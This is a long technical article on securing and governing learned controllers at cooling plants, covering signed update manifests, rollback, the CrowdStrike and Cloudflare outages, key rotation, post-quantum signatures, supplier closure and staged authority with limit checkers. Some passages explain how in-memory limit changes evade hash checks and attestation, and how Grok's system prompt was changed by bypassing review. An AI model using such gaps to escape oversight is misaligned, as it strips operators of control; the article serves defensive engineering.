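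A valve actuator or wireless temperature sensor may have too little memory for several signed lists. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, designed the Software Updates for Internet of Things (SUIT) manifest for such devices. The manifest is one compact signed file that contains a sequence number, the maker and model of the device, the hash of the new software, and the steps for installing and starting it.

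| Attack | TUF | Uptane | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying an old release | Version numbers of signed lists cannot go down | The same, plus a release counter for each file | The sequence number cannot go down |
| Withholding a new release | The timestamp expires | The same, with a secure clock | Optional expiry date |
| Mixing incompatible parts | The snapshot fixes which lists belong together | The same, plus the director's compatibility checks and hardware lists | Checks on the device model and on required components |

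TUF's snapshot shows only that the supplier published the lists together. If the supplier publishes two parts that don't work together, every check succeeds.

### Going back under a higher number

Suppose release 8, a later retraining, runs the pumps harder than it should, and the owner wants to reinstall release 7. The protection against rollback attacks blocks the reinstallation, because the plant's computer cannot distinguish an owner who has a good reason to install an old release from an attacker.

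The owner can go back to an old release by approving its content again under a higher number. To return to release 7, for example, the owner creates and signs release 9 with the same weights, limits and software. TUF's version checks apply to the signed lists, not the files' contents, so a new list can include old files. In Uptane, the old file gets a higher release counter, and in SUIT, a new manifest with a higher sequence number contains the old hash. An attacker can't do this without the approvers' keys.

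Signing takes time and problems may start at night, so the owner can prepare release 9 as a fallback before installing release 8 and keep it on site with a short expiry date. If release 8 works, the owner discards release 9 and numbers the next new release 10. The computer should raise its stored minimum release number only after the engineer accepts the new release, so that during the trial in step 7 it can return to the old slot without a new signature.

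Approving an older release again also makes somebody check whether it still suits the plant. When the owner installs release 7, release 6 is still in the other slot. If a contractor has replaced the chiller since engineers tested release 6, that release may no longer be safe, so the plant should go to the fallback controller if release 7 fails.

### What has to return with the files

Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, defines a configuration as the code, data, input definitions, weights, prompt and execution environment together, and notes that reproducing past behaviour means fixing all of them. He is writing about AI software in general. A plant has additional items, which need different treatment:

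- Data formats: if release 8 stores its log in a new format, release 7 may be unable to read the last month. Engineers should test the old release on data that the new one wrote.
- Calibration: if a technician changed a transmitter's range for release 8, release 7 will misread it until somebody changes the range back. A sensor that the technician replaced because it was faulty should stay, with its new calibration.
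- Controller memory: some of it should come from the backup and some from the plant as it is now.

A PID loop's memory is its integral term, which builds up to the valve opening the plant needs. Suppose the backup was made when the cooling branch was clean and the valve stood at 80%. Fouling has since moved the valve to 94%. If an engineer restores the old integral term, the valve jumps back to 80% and delivers 80 × 0.765 = 61.2 kW against a demand of 72 kW. The 5,000 kg of water then warms at almost 2 °C an hour until the loop corrects itself. The engineer should instead set the integral term from the valve's present position so that the valve doesn't jump during the switch.

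Restoring can take much longer than reverting, as happened at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a clean-up program that should have deleted only the blocks of internet addresses that customers had asked to remove. Because of an error in its query, it began working through all of them. An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks. Many customers could switch their addresses back on, but for about 300 blocks the program had also deleted related settings. Restoring the last of those took another four hours and 17 minutes.

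Tuber and Trumic explain that one database held both the settings customers wanted and the settings in operation, so engineers had no separate record to return to. The company is now separating the two. The signed manifest gives a plant a separate record of its intended settings, provided that nothing on the control computer can overwrite the stored copy.

Restoring a backup does not reverse every effect of a release. If the branch has warmed from 7 to 9 °C and has 10 kW of cooling to spare, returning to the old settings takes seconds, but cooling the water back to 7 °C takes about 70 minutes. If a chiller tripped during that time, the operators would have less warning than usual. Damaged servers, off-specification product and wear from repeated starts would remain after the old settings were restored.

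### Two faulty configuration files

Few companies publish detailed accounts of failed updates. The two best recent accounts come from internet companies, and neither failure involved an industrial AI controller. In both cases, a company that released its software in stages sent a configuration file everywhere at once.

#### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the Windows kernel. The company updates the program occasionally, but much more often it sends out configuration files that tell the program what to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the July 2024 crashes of Windows computers to a new type of rule introduced that February. The rule type was defined with 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20.

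Nobody noticed because the tests and the first rules all accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never tried to read it. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the new type passed a stress test on 5 March, and the four rules released in March and April worked as expected. CrowdStrike trusted the next release partly because of this record.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. A checking program approved the file because the program relied on the definition and also assumed 21 inputs. On customers' machines, the software read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. The company withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that more than eight million devices crashed,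 an average of over 100,000 a minute.

Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed. The number of connected Windows machines did not return to about 99% of its level before the update until 29 July, ten days later. The remaining gap was within the normal weekly variation.

The company found six faults, and fixing any one of them might have prevented the failure. No check compared the number of inputs when engineers built the program, and none checked the length of the list when the program ran. The tests did not try specific values in every field, the checking program had a logic error, and nobody ran each new rule in the actual software before release. The company also sent the rules to all customers at once. It has since added the missing checks and now releases rules to larger and larger groups, waiting after each one.

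CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that the software now detects repeated crashes and switches to a safe mode by itself. Customers can set different schedules for test machines and critical ones, or stay on a particular version. A plant owner should ask a supplier for the same options.

#### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request to a website comes from a person or a program. A "feature file" lists the model's inputs, and a database query regenerates it every five minutes. As Cloudflare (2025) explains, a change to database permissions at 11:05 UTC on 18 November made the query return duplicate rows. The model normally used about 60 inputs, and the software had room for 200. The duplicates pushed the new file past that limit, and the software crashed instead of rejecting it.

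Websites began returning errors by 11:28. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so the query produced good and bad files at random, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack. At about 13:37 they concluded that the file was the cause. They stopped distributing new files at 14:24, inserted an old one and forced a restart, and most traffic was flowing by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

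Customers on an older version of the software saw no errors, but the model gave every request a score of zero, so those who blocked suspected bots were likely to block real visitors. In a controller, a failure that raises no error is arguably more worrying than one that does, because the controller can move a valve based on a wrong number if the format is valid.

A signature would not have prevented either failure, because both files came from the legitimate source. Cloudflare now treats files from its own systems with the same suspicion as files from users.

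Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) describes the later changes, which also respond to a second outage in December 2025. A new system releases configuration gradually, monitors the results and automatically reverses the change if they worsen. If a program can't read a new file, it keeps using the last good one. The company estimates that the November file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. However, the February outage happened during a change that was part of this work.

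Cloudflare also found that its security systems had kept engineers from the tools they needed, and that customers could not log in because the login page depended on a service that was down. It set up backup access for 18 key services and held a drill with more than 200 people in April 2026. The equivalent at a plant is an operator who can return to the old release, and has practised doing so, with the network down and the supplier's office closed.

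### Rolling out across forty plants

Both companies could have detected their faults within minutes on a small group of machines. A learned controller can also harm a plant slowly, so a supplier with 40 cooling plants has to decide how long to wait between groups.

If a bad release shifts a plant's daily residual by half a standard deviation, a CUSUM chart with the sample manifest's settings (k = 0.25, h = 10) takes 37 days on average to detect the shift at one plant. Detection often takes longer than average, so the supplier must wait about nine weeks to catch the shift nine times out of ten. With several plants, the supplier can chart their average residual. If the plants vary independently, the average of four scatters half as much, so the same shift is twice as large relative to the scatter.

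| Plants with the new release | Shift in the pooled residual | Average days to detect | Wait for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 37 | 63 days |
| 4 | 1 | 14 | 21 days |
| 16 | 2 | 6.4 | 9 days |
| 40 | 3.2 | about 4 | |

The last 24 plants get the release after 93 days. If the supplier updated all 40 plants together, it would detect the shift in about four days, but by then they would have run badly for a total of 160 plant-days, compared with 37 when a single plant goes first. Staging therefore cuts the harm from this slow shift to about a quarter. It helps far more with a fault that appears immediately, which would stop one plant instead of 40.

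These waiting times are based on the assumptions that the release affects every plant in the same way, that the plants don't share weather, and that the fault is present from the start. A nine-week trial that begins in October contains no heatwave, so monitoring it won't reveal a fault that appears only in extreme heat. The supplier could wait a year, or continue the rollout but restrict the release to milder conditions until it has been through a summer somewhere.

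The choice of the first plant also matters. Cloudflare starts some updates with non-paying customers and moves more slowly with critical services. A cooling supplier might start with an office building and leave the hospital until last. However, the supplier will learn little about a hospital from an office that is empty at night, so the second group should include plants of every important type.

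Waiting to install a new release is risky when the old one is dangerous. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare sent out files quickly because attackers change their methods quickly, which is still a good reason. Cooling plants rarely need updates that quickly. If release 7 turned out to let server rooms overheat, the supplier could switch all 40 plants to the fallback controller that day and still introduce the corrected model in stages.

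### Checking what is running

A plant that installed release 7 correctly may be running something else a year later. Configuration drift often starts when someone makes a sensible temporary change, such as widening a limit during a repair, and nobody reverses it. The simplest check is a program that hashes the installed files every night and compares the hashes with the manifest, so an edited limit shows up the next morning.

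This check relies on the computer to report honestly about itself, and an intruder who controls the computer can make the program return the expected hashes. Measured boot makes this harder. As the computer starts, each program hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash to a security chip. The chip combines it with the value it already holds:

new value = SHA-256(old value followed by the new hash)

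Software can add to this value but can't set it to a chosen number, so a later program can't erase the evidence of an earlier one. The final value depends on every program in the sequence and on their order.

Remote attestation lets another computer check the result. That computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number together with its stored value, using a key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an earlier answer. Uptane uses a related method, in which each of a vehicle's computers signs a report containing the hash of its installed software and a number that changes with each report. The director compares these reports with its inventory.

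Measured boot records what the computer loaded when it started, and a plant controller may run for a year without a restart. If an operator raises the water temperature limit only in memory, neither file hashes nor attestation will detect the change. The chip will still give a correctly signed answer, even though the model can now exceed the approved 8 °C. A restart would silently restore the old limit, which could confuse anyone later investigating an overheated room.

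| Check | Limit changed in the file | Limit changed in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly hashes | Found the next morning | Missed |
| Measured boot with attestation | Found after the next restart, if start-up also hashes the settings | Missed |
| Reading the active settings back from the program | Found once the program loads the file | Found, if the program reports honestly |
| Targets recorded by the plant's control system | Found when the model asks for more than 8 °C | Found when the model asks for more than 8 °C |

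The last check uses the distributed control system's record of every target it receives, so it does not depend on the AI controller's computer. A single target of 8.6 °C proves that the approved limit is not in force, but the model may not produce one until a hot afternoon. An engineer can find out sooner by disconnecting the running controller's output from the plant, feeding it a stored test case that calls for 10 °C, and checking that it outputs 8 °C.

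## Keeping keys, signers and suppliers in order for decades

Every check on a release depends on a few private keys. Over 20 years, the people who hold them will change jobs, the keys will need replacing, and the supplier may close.

### Who may approve a release

For each release at the cooling plant, the author trains the model, the validator tests it, and the operations manager, representing the site owner, accepts the risk of running it. These should be three different people, because an author tends to test for mistakes they have already thought of, and an operations manager with a deadline has a reason to approve a weak release.

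The plant's update program should count the signatures on each release and refuse any release that has too few, because a written rule doesn't stop someone who can copy files onto the control computer. TUF lets an owner set this threshold for each role, and it counts each key only once, however often it has signed. But a program can't detect whether one person holds two keys, so the owner needs a register of who holds each key. *Offline Factory TUF Keys*, a guide to managing fleets of devices, describes a system in which production releases need two signatures.

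Suppose each signer is available on 95% of days, independently of the others. The possible rules then compare as follows:

| Rule | Days on which a release can be signed | Stolen keys needed to forge a release | Can a release skip the validator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 99.99% | 1 | Yes |
| Any two of the three | 99.3% | 2 | Yes |
| All three | 86% | 3 | No |
| Validator or deputy, plus site owner or deputy | 99.5% | 2, one from each pair | No |

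Requiring two of three signatures is popular because releases can continue when one signer is absent, and a thief with one key cannot approve a release. However, it lets the author and the operations manager install a model that nobody has tested. The last rule prevents this, and the author then signs only a claim about how the model was made. A TUF role treats all its keys as equal, so this rule needs two roles and an update program that requires approval from both.

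Signers should generate their private keys inside a hardware device, such as a USB token, that signs on request but never releases the key. A PIN and a physical button prevent malware from signing when the signer is away. Malware on the signer's laptop could still display release 8 while sending the token something else to sign. Two signers can catch this substitution by computing the manifest's hash on separate computers and reading it to each other.

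Stopping the AI should never require a signature, so most emergencies don't need a new release. For the rest, the owner can define an emergency route in advance. For example, an on-call engineer could sign alone to lower the limit on water temperature, and the program would accept that release for 72 hours if all the other files matched the approved ones. It would alert the other signers at once and log the release on a computer where the engineer can't edit the record. If nobody added a second signature in time, the fallback controller would take over. The owner needs to list the permitted changes, because a tighter limit is not always safer; a lower cap on fan speed, for instance, could overheat a server room.

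### The change to Grok's prompt in May 2025

Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies. xAI called the change unauthorised but did not name the person who made it. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, the company admitted that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

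xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and to set up a team that would monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did publish a collection of prompts, but the collection was incomplete. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI blamed several lines in its instructions. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, found that one of these lines did not appear anywhere in the published history. He concluded that xAI was publishing prompts by hand and urged the company to automate it. A few days later, xAI made further changes to the prompt and did publish them.

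Outsiders have no comparable way to check the other two promises. Reviewers may have approved the faulty lines in the July incident, so it does not show that anyone bypassed review again. Everything known about the cause of the May incident also comes from xAI.

xAI had a review process, but its servers evidently accepted a prompt that had not been through it. If the servers had loaded only prompts with two valid signatures, one person acting alone could not have made the change, unless that person could also switch off the check. At the cooling plant, the people who can edit the controller's settings should therefore not administer the program that verifies them.

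### Seven generations of keys

If the owner replaces every signing key after three years, the plant goes through seven generations of keys and six handovers. At each handover, the plant has to accept the new keys and reject any false ones from an attacker.

TUF handles key changes with a numbered root file that lists the trusted keys. A new root file needs enough signatures from both the keys in the old file and the keys in the new one. Signatures from the old keys show that the previous signers agreed to the handover, and signatures from the new keys show that the new signers hold the keys listed for them. If each file requires two signatures, replacing all the keys takes four.

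A device that has missed several handovers works through the root files one at a time. Suppose the owner issues a root file every year and changes the keys in years 4, 7, 10, 13, 16 and 19. A spare control computer goes into storage in year 8 and comes out in year 14:

| Root file | Keys it lists | Signatures the spare computer checks |
|---|---|---|
| 8, already stored | Generation 3 | None |
| 9 | Generation 3 | Two from generation 3 |
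| 10 | Generation 4 | Two from generation 3 and two from generation 4 |
| 11 and 12 | Generation 4 | Two from generation 4 on each |
| 13 | Generation 5 | Two from generation 4 and two from generation 5 |
| 14 | Generation 5 | Two from generation 5 |

Files 9 to 13 have expired by then, but the computer still accepts them as steps to the last file, which is the only one that must be current. If the owner has lost file 11, the computer can't get past file 10, so someone has to archive every root file for the life of the plant. Software may also limit the number of steps. The client described in FINOS's *Tool release metadata* stops after 32 new root files in one session, which is enough for 20 yearly files.

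Old private keys are dangerous as long as any device still trusts them. A thief with two generation 3 keys could give the spare computer a false file 9 that lists the thief's own keys. The expiry date would not help, because the thief chooses it. The signers should therefore destroy their old keys after each handover. TUF's specification calls safe recovery "nearly impossible" once a thief has enough root keys to meet the threshold, and engineers then have to install new root keys by hand.

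Staff turnover can break the chain even without an attack. Suppose each of three signers has a 10% chance of leaving in any year, that their keys become unusable when they leave, and that the owner replaces keys only at the handovers. After three years, there is an 18% chance that fewer than two signers are left to authorise the next generation. Over six handovers, the chance that this happens at least once is about 70%. The owner should replace a departing signer's key before their last day, which takes one extra root file.

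### Revocation, timestamps and expired certificates

To revoke a key in TUF, the root signers issue a new root file without it. A certificate authority instead publishes a signed list of the certificates it has revoked.

Revoking a key raises doubts about everything it signed, including good releases from years ago. A trusted timestamp can settle most of these doubts by showing that a signature existed before the key was stolen. The signing program sends the hash of each new signature to a timestamping service, which returns a signed statement of the hash and the time. Because the time comes from the service, a thief can't backdate the timestamp by setting back a laptop's clock.

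Suppose a signer last used a token on 3 March and finds it missing on 20 March. Signatures timestamped 3 March or earlier are still good evidence. Those from the following 17 days are suspect, so the cut-off should be the last day the signer knows the key was safe, not the day the signer noticed the loss.

Timestamps also make it possible to verify a release after its signing certificate has expired. The validator signed release 7 in year 6 with a certificate that expired in year 9. When the control computer restarts in year 10, a check of the expiry date alone rejects the release. A timestamp, like an entry in Sigstore's log, lets the program confirm that the certificate was valid when the validator signed. The program should then check the current list of releases to see whether release 7 is still approved.

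| What has happened | Is the old signature still evidence? | May the release keep running? |
|---|---|---|
| The certificate expired after signing | Yes, with a timestamp | Yes, if the current list includes it |
| A thief took the key after signing | Yes, with an earlier timestamp | Yes, if the current list includes it |
| A thief took the key and there is no timestamp | No | Only after somebody compares the files with a trusted copy and signs again |
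| The owner withdrew the release | Yes | No |

The timestamping service's certificate also expires. An archivist should therefore get a new timestamp every few years, covering both the old signature and the old timestamp, while they can still be verified.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes three layers of keys for AI providers. A root key kept in protected hardware lasts for years, keys for signing models last for months, and keys for signing answers last for days or weeks. After replacing an answer-signing key, the provider would leave the old one on its public list for 30 days and then move it to an archive. An owner investigating a nine-year-old decision would need that archive, so it is safer to save the key when each answer arrives. The proposal was an individual draft submitted to the IETF, not a standard, and it expired on 2 October 2026.

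A short expiry period limits how long a plant can trust a revoked key but, as with lists of releases, a disconnected site needs a longer one. A plant that imports files every three months might allow 15 weeks, which also gives a thief up to 15 weeks to use a stolen key. If two signatures are required, one stolen key is not enough during that time. The owner can also phone the site and have an engineer disable the key by hand. A false call could do little harm, because disabling a key only blocks new installations.

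### Signatures that withstand quantum computers

The common signature algorithms, RSA and ECDSA, rely on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve, though nobody has built one yet. An attacker with such a computer could calculate a private key from the public key and sign anything.

Encrypted messages are already at risk because an attacker can record them now and decrypt them later. Live Trading News' *Post-Quantum Has a Deadline* points out that forging a signature, by contrast, requires a working quantum computer on the day of the forgery. Signatures are therefore less urgent for a website that can change its software next month, but a valve actuator installed in 2027 may still be accepting ECDSA signatures in 2047. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports NIST's advice that designers must build in quantum-resistant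 signatures from the start if equipment will be in service for many years and can't update its signature-checking code.

#### Stateful hash-based signatures and ML-DSA

A hash-based signature relies only on a secure hash function. In LMS, one of the types NIST approves, the signer creates a set of one-time keys, for example 1,024. The signer hashes their public parts in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on for ten levels until one hash remains. That last hash is the core of the public key. Each signature contains the one-time signature, the position of its key in the set, and the ten other hashes needed to recompute that last hash.

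Signing with a one-time key reveals part of its secret. Signing twice with the same key reveals more, and may let an attacker forge a third signature. The signer's device must therefore keep a record, called the "state", of which keys it has used. Restoring the device from last month's backup would make it reuse the keys it has used since then.

ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024, relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. It has no state to keep. Regenscheid (2026), in slides for NIST, gives the sizes of its smallest version:

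| | LMS with 1,024 one-time keys | ML-DSA-44 |
|---|---|---|
| Public key | 56 bytes | 1,312 bytes |
| Signature | 1,452 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
| Verification | About 4,400 short hashes, with very little code | Lattice arithmetic, usually faster but with more code |
| Signatures per key | 1,024 | No practical limit |
| Backup of the private key | Dangerous | Routine |
| Main risk | Using a one-time key twice | Newer mathematics and more complex software |

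Both are much larger than an ECDSA signature, which takes 64 bytes. The extra size makes no difference to a control computer that loads a one-gigabyte model. Hashing that file takes about 16 million steps, so 4,400 more are negligible. The difference can matter to a wireless temperature sensor.

LMS suits root files and releases, because a plant needs only a few dozen signatures for each in 20 years. It suits weekly timestamps less well, because 20 years of them would use up the whole set of one-time keys. NIST forbids the hardware that holds an LMS key from exporting it. This prevents a restored backup from reusing one-time keys, but if the device breaks, its unused keys are lost. The owner therefore needs a second device with its own key, already listed in the root file.

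A third option, SLH-DSA, is hash-based and stateless, but its signatures are at least 7,856 bytes long. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* lists an April 2026 draft that adds versions for keys that sign only a limited number of times.

LMS is probably the best choice for a small device with fixed code, and ML-DSA is easier to manage on the control computer. The owner should still be able to replace either. Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* reports that two researchers at KU Leuven broke SIKE, an encryption method NIST was still considering in 2022, within 62 minutes and without a quantum computer.

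#### Official dates

NIST published its final timetable on 27 October 2026 in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). The table adds dates from a vendor's comparison of official calendars in Live Trading News and from *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*, a list kept by GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body.

| Authority | Date | Scope |
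|---|---|---|
| NIST | Old algorithms deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 | NIST standards and guidelines |
| US Executive Order 14412 | New signatures by 31 December 2031 | Federal high-value and high-impact systems |
| US National Security Agency | New algorithms only by 2030 | Software and firmware signing for national security systems |
| European Union | End of 2030 for high-risk uses, end of 2035 for medium-risk | Roadmap for member states |
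| United Kingdom | 2031 for the highest priorities, 2035 for everything | National guidance |
| Czech Republic | As soon as possible | Firmware and software signing |

Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) explains that "deprecated" means people may still use an algorithm but have to assess the risk themselves. The federal dates do not bind a private cooling plant, but they will affect it because suppliers who sell to the government will have to change their products.

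The schedule may slip. Earlier algorithm changes took 10 to 20 years, according to NIST. MeriTalk reports that US government auditors examined 24 federal agencies and found that none had fully adopted all three preparations they looked for.

#### Changing algorithms at the plant

A plant commissioned in 2027 with three-year keys has handovers in 2030, 2033 and 2036. The first is the best time to change algorithms. The 2033 handover is the last chance to do so before NIST's final date, because keys issued then would stay in use until 2036, after that date has passed.

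The engineers first install a program that can check ML-DSA signatures, in a release signed with the old type of signature. They issue a root file with ML-DSA keys only after that program is installed. A spare computer that was in storage throughout can't check the new signatures, so it rejects the root file and can't catch up until an engineer updates its verification program by hand. By then, a quantum computer might be able to recover the old keys that the spare still trusts, so the engineer should check the program against a hash from another source.

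During a change of signature algorithm, the owner can sign each release with both the old and new algorithms and have the plant require both signatures. A forger would then have to break both algorithms, whereas breaking the weaker one would be enough if the plant accepted either signature. NIST regards such combinations as temporary because they add cost and complexity.

Once quantum computers can forge ECDSA signatures, an ECDSA signature on a record from year 6 no longer proves much, because someone could have forged it recently. Adding a new timestamp with a quantum-resistant signature before such forgery becomes possible preserves the proof.

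### When the supplier closes or withdraws the model

Suppose the company that supplied the cooling controller goes bankrupt in year 11. If it held the root keys, the last root file expires within a year and the plant can't accept another release from anyone. Whoever buys the company's assets may also acquire its signing keys, and could then approve software for the plant.

The owner can avoid both problems by holding the root keys from the start and delegating the signing of certain files to the supplier. TUF allows this, and the role that delegated can cancel the delegation by signing a new list. When the supplier closes, the owner replaces its key with a new contractor's. This is harder to set up later, especially if a device has the supplier's key burned into a chip.

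Under an escrow agreement, an independent agent stores material the owner does not normally receive and hands it over if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops providing support. The deposit is mainly source code for an ordinary program, but for a learned controller it should also contain the weights before conversion, the training program, the reward function, the simulator, the scoring program and the training data or a way to obtain it.

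An untested deposit may be worthless, so once a year an engineer from outside the supplier should rebuild the control program and convert the model from the deposit alone, then compare the hashes with the manifest. This requires the original compiler, libraries and settings, which engineers can store as a virtual machine, a file that reproduces an entire computer. Training usually involves too much randomness for the hashes to match, so a retrained model has to pass the revalidation tests instead. The engineer should also work without a connection to the supplier, in case the software needs a licence server to start.

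Escrow rarely helps with a hosted language model, because the provider will not normally deposit the weights. When the provider withdraws the model, the owner still has the prompt, the tool list and a log of past answers, but cannot find out how the model would answer a new question. A replacement is a new model, so it needs the full set of tests. The sample revalidation took 42 days for shadow running alone, so a contract with 30 days' notice would leave the plant on its fallback. An owner who uses a model with downloadable weights can keep a copy, along with hardware that can run it.

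#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from 11 December 2027, sets minimum security duties for products with digital elements. Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use the product. The period must last at least five years, unless the expected use is shorter, and manufacturers must tell buyers the month and year it ends. They must also keep each security update available for ten years after its release, or until the support period ends if that is later.

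The Act's preamble notes that industrial control systems often run for much longer than five years. The manufacturer of a 20-year controller would therefore struggle to justify offering only the five-year minimum, but the Act does not automatically require 20 years of support. With five years of support, the cooling plant would have no guaranteed security updates for 15 of its 20 years, so the owner should negotiate the end date for support before buying.

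The support required under the Act concerns security vulnerabilities, so the manufacturer need not retrain a model that no longer suits a heat exchanger because the exchanger has fouled. Products sold before December 2027 are mostly exempt unless somebody substantially modifies them.

A bankrupt manufacturer can't supply updates, even if the law requires them. Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that is about to close must warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users. The Act's preamble encourages manufacturers to consider releasing their source code when support ends, but the Act does not require them to place it in escrow.

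#### What the owner can still prove or repair

| Task after the supplier has closed | What the owner needs |
|---|---|
| Prove that the running files are the ones approved in year 6 | Manifest, signatures, public keys and renewed timestamps |
| Show which tests they passed | Revalidation record and, ideally, the test data |
| Lower the limit on water temperature | The owner's own signing keys |
| Replace a dead control computer | Compatible hardware or a virtual machine, and software that starts without a licence server |
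| Correct a fault in the control program | Source code, build tools and a programmer who can learn the system |
| Retrain for another new chiller | Training program, simulator, plant data and a validator |
| Reproduce a withdrawn hosted model | Nothing will do it; the log shows only past answers |

The material for the first two tasks is cheap to keep. Apart from the test data, it may fit on one drive, and the main expense is an hour or two of work every few years to renew the timestamps and check that the files still open. Keeping the ability to repair costs far more, because it depends on people as well as files. An owner whose fallback can run the plant indefinitely at a somewhat higher electricity bill may reasonably decide not to pay for that ability. If the fallback can run the plant for only a few days, the owner should arrange the escrow, the rehearsals and a second contractor before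 signing the purchase contract.

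## Granting, narrowing and withdrawing the controller's authority

A signature establishes which release may run. How much that release may do at a given time is a separate decision, and the owner must be able to change it within minutes, since testing and signing a new release takes much longer.

### Action, range, rate, duration and conditions

"The model manages the chilled water" is too vague for a program to enforce. Suppose that in year eight the owner of the cooling plant adds a storage tank of chilled water, which halves the speed at which the water warms after a chiller trip, from 1 °C to 0.5 °C a minute. Release 7 could set a target no higher than 8 °C. The engineers now test and sign a release with a wider range, and its authority over the target might look like this:

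| Part | Entry | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Set the chilled-water target. Only operators and the fallback controller may start or stop a chiller | An update adds an output, and nobody decides whether the model may use it |
| Range | 6 to 10 °C | Server rooms overheat |
| Rate | At most 0.5 °C per five-minute cycle and 20 °C of total movement a day | A sudden drop in the target loads every chiller at once |
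| Duration | Until 31 March next year | The approval outlives the tests behind it |
| Conditions | Outdoor temperature up to 38 °C, load up to 9 MW, standby chiller ready, storage tank cold | The model uses a range that is safe only with the standby |

The daily total matters because a limit on each step does not limit how many steps the model takes. At 0.5 °C per cycle, the model could move the target back and forth by a total of 144 °C in a day without leaving the range.

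Software can guarantee limits on the controller's own output, but limits on what the plant does next are harder to guarantee. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the chiller trials on a university campus and in a mixed-use building. The controller had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings, which it could only predict. The building managers could easily tell whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down all their rules, and some combinations of rules left no permitted action.

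### From advice to automatic control

A new controller should gain authority in steps, because each step produces evidence that the one before it could not.

| Step | Evidence needed before taking it |
|---|---|
| The model advises | Replay and simulation within limits, correct units on live data |
| Operators enter the actions they accept | Several weeks of advice that operators found sensible, with a reason recorded for each refusal |
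| The model acts within 7 to 8 °C | The plant responded to the entered actions as predicted, the limit checker and fallback passed their tests, and operators have practised taking over |
| The model acts within 6 to 10 °C | A summer in the narrow range without a breach, simulated faults at both ends of the wide range, and live trials there while an operator watches |

When a model only advises, operators may do something else, so engineers learn little about the advice from the plant's response. Once operators enter the proposals themselves, as they did at Yokkaichi for six months, engineers can measure the response to every accepted proposal, but the refused ones remain untried. If operators refuse 5% of 288 proposals a day, closing the loop introduces about 14 actions a day of a type never tested on the plant, probably the boldest ones. Before closing the loop, engineers should review the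 refusals and either add a limit that excludes such actions or test them deliberately.

### Google's cooling controller, 2016 to 2022

Google's data centres went through the same steps. Google switched its machine-learning system on and off at a live data centre and reported that the system's recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40% (Google, 2016). *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) says the company went further because the operators, though they had learned from the recommendations, found that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether the system could do it for them.

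By August 2018 the AI was controlling the cooling directly at several sites. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the results of possible actions and discarded actions whose predicted results were too uncertain. It checked the best action against a list of limits that the operators had written. The data centre's own control system checked the instruction against a separate set of limits before carrying it out. If the AI broke a limit, the plant moved smoothly to a neutral state. Operators could switch from AI control to conventional rules at any time. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) also reported that the algorithm ran by itself but a person could intervene.

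Google gave the system a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings as a result. Compared with the period before AI control, efficiency was about 12% better at launch and about 30% better nine months later. The company planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

Luo and colleagues, most of them from DeepMind and Google, later used a similar algorithm in other buildings during the two trials with Trane, a supplier of building controls. Again the site's own system checked each action and could alter it or return to the rule-based controller. The two controllers alternated daily, so there were dozens of handovers. The researchers left out the first two hours of data after each handover because the outgoing controller's effects lingered.

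Some limits in the trials were so tight that both the AI and the rule-based controller broke them, and the team revised them with Trane while the trials were running. The software that passed the AI's decisions to the equipment also changed several times. The paper is about the two buildings, so it does not establish whether Google widened the range in its data centres or how often operators there left AI control.

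Sources differ on whether the AI in the data centres uses reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source, but Luo and colleagues call their own reinforcement-learning algorithm similar to the one used there. The answer makes little difference to the controller's authority, since both checks would work the same way with any model.

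### The limit checker and the time needed for fallback

A limit checker is a program that examines each command before it reaches the equipment. It should run on a separate computer, contain no learned parts, and be short enough for an engineer to review line by line. It also needs its own temperature sensor. If the checker and the model share a sensor that reads two degrees low, both will treat water at 12 °C as if it were 10 °C.

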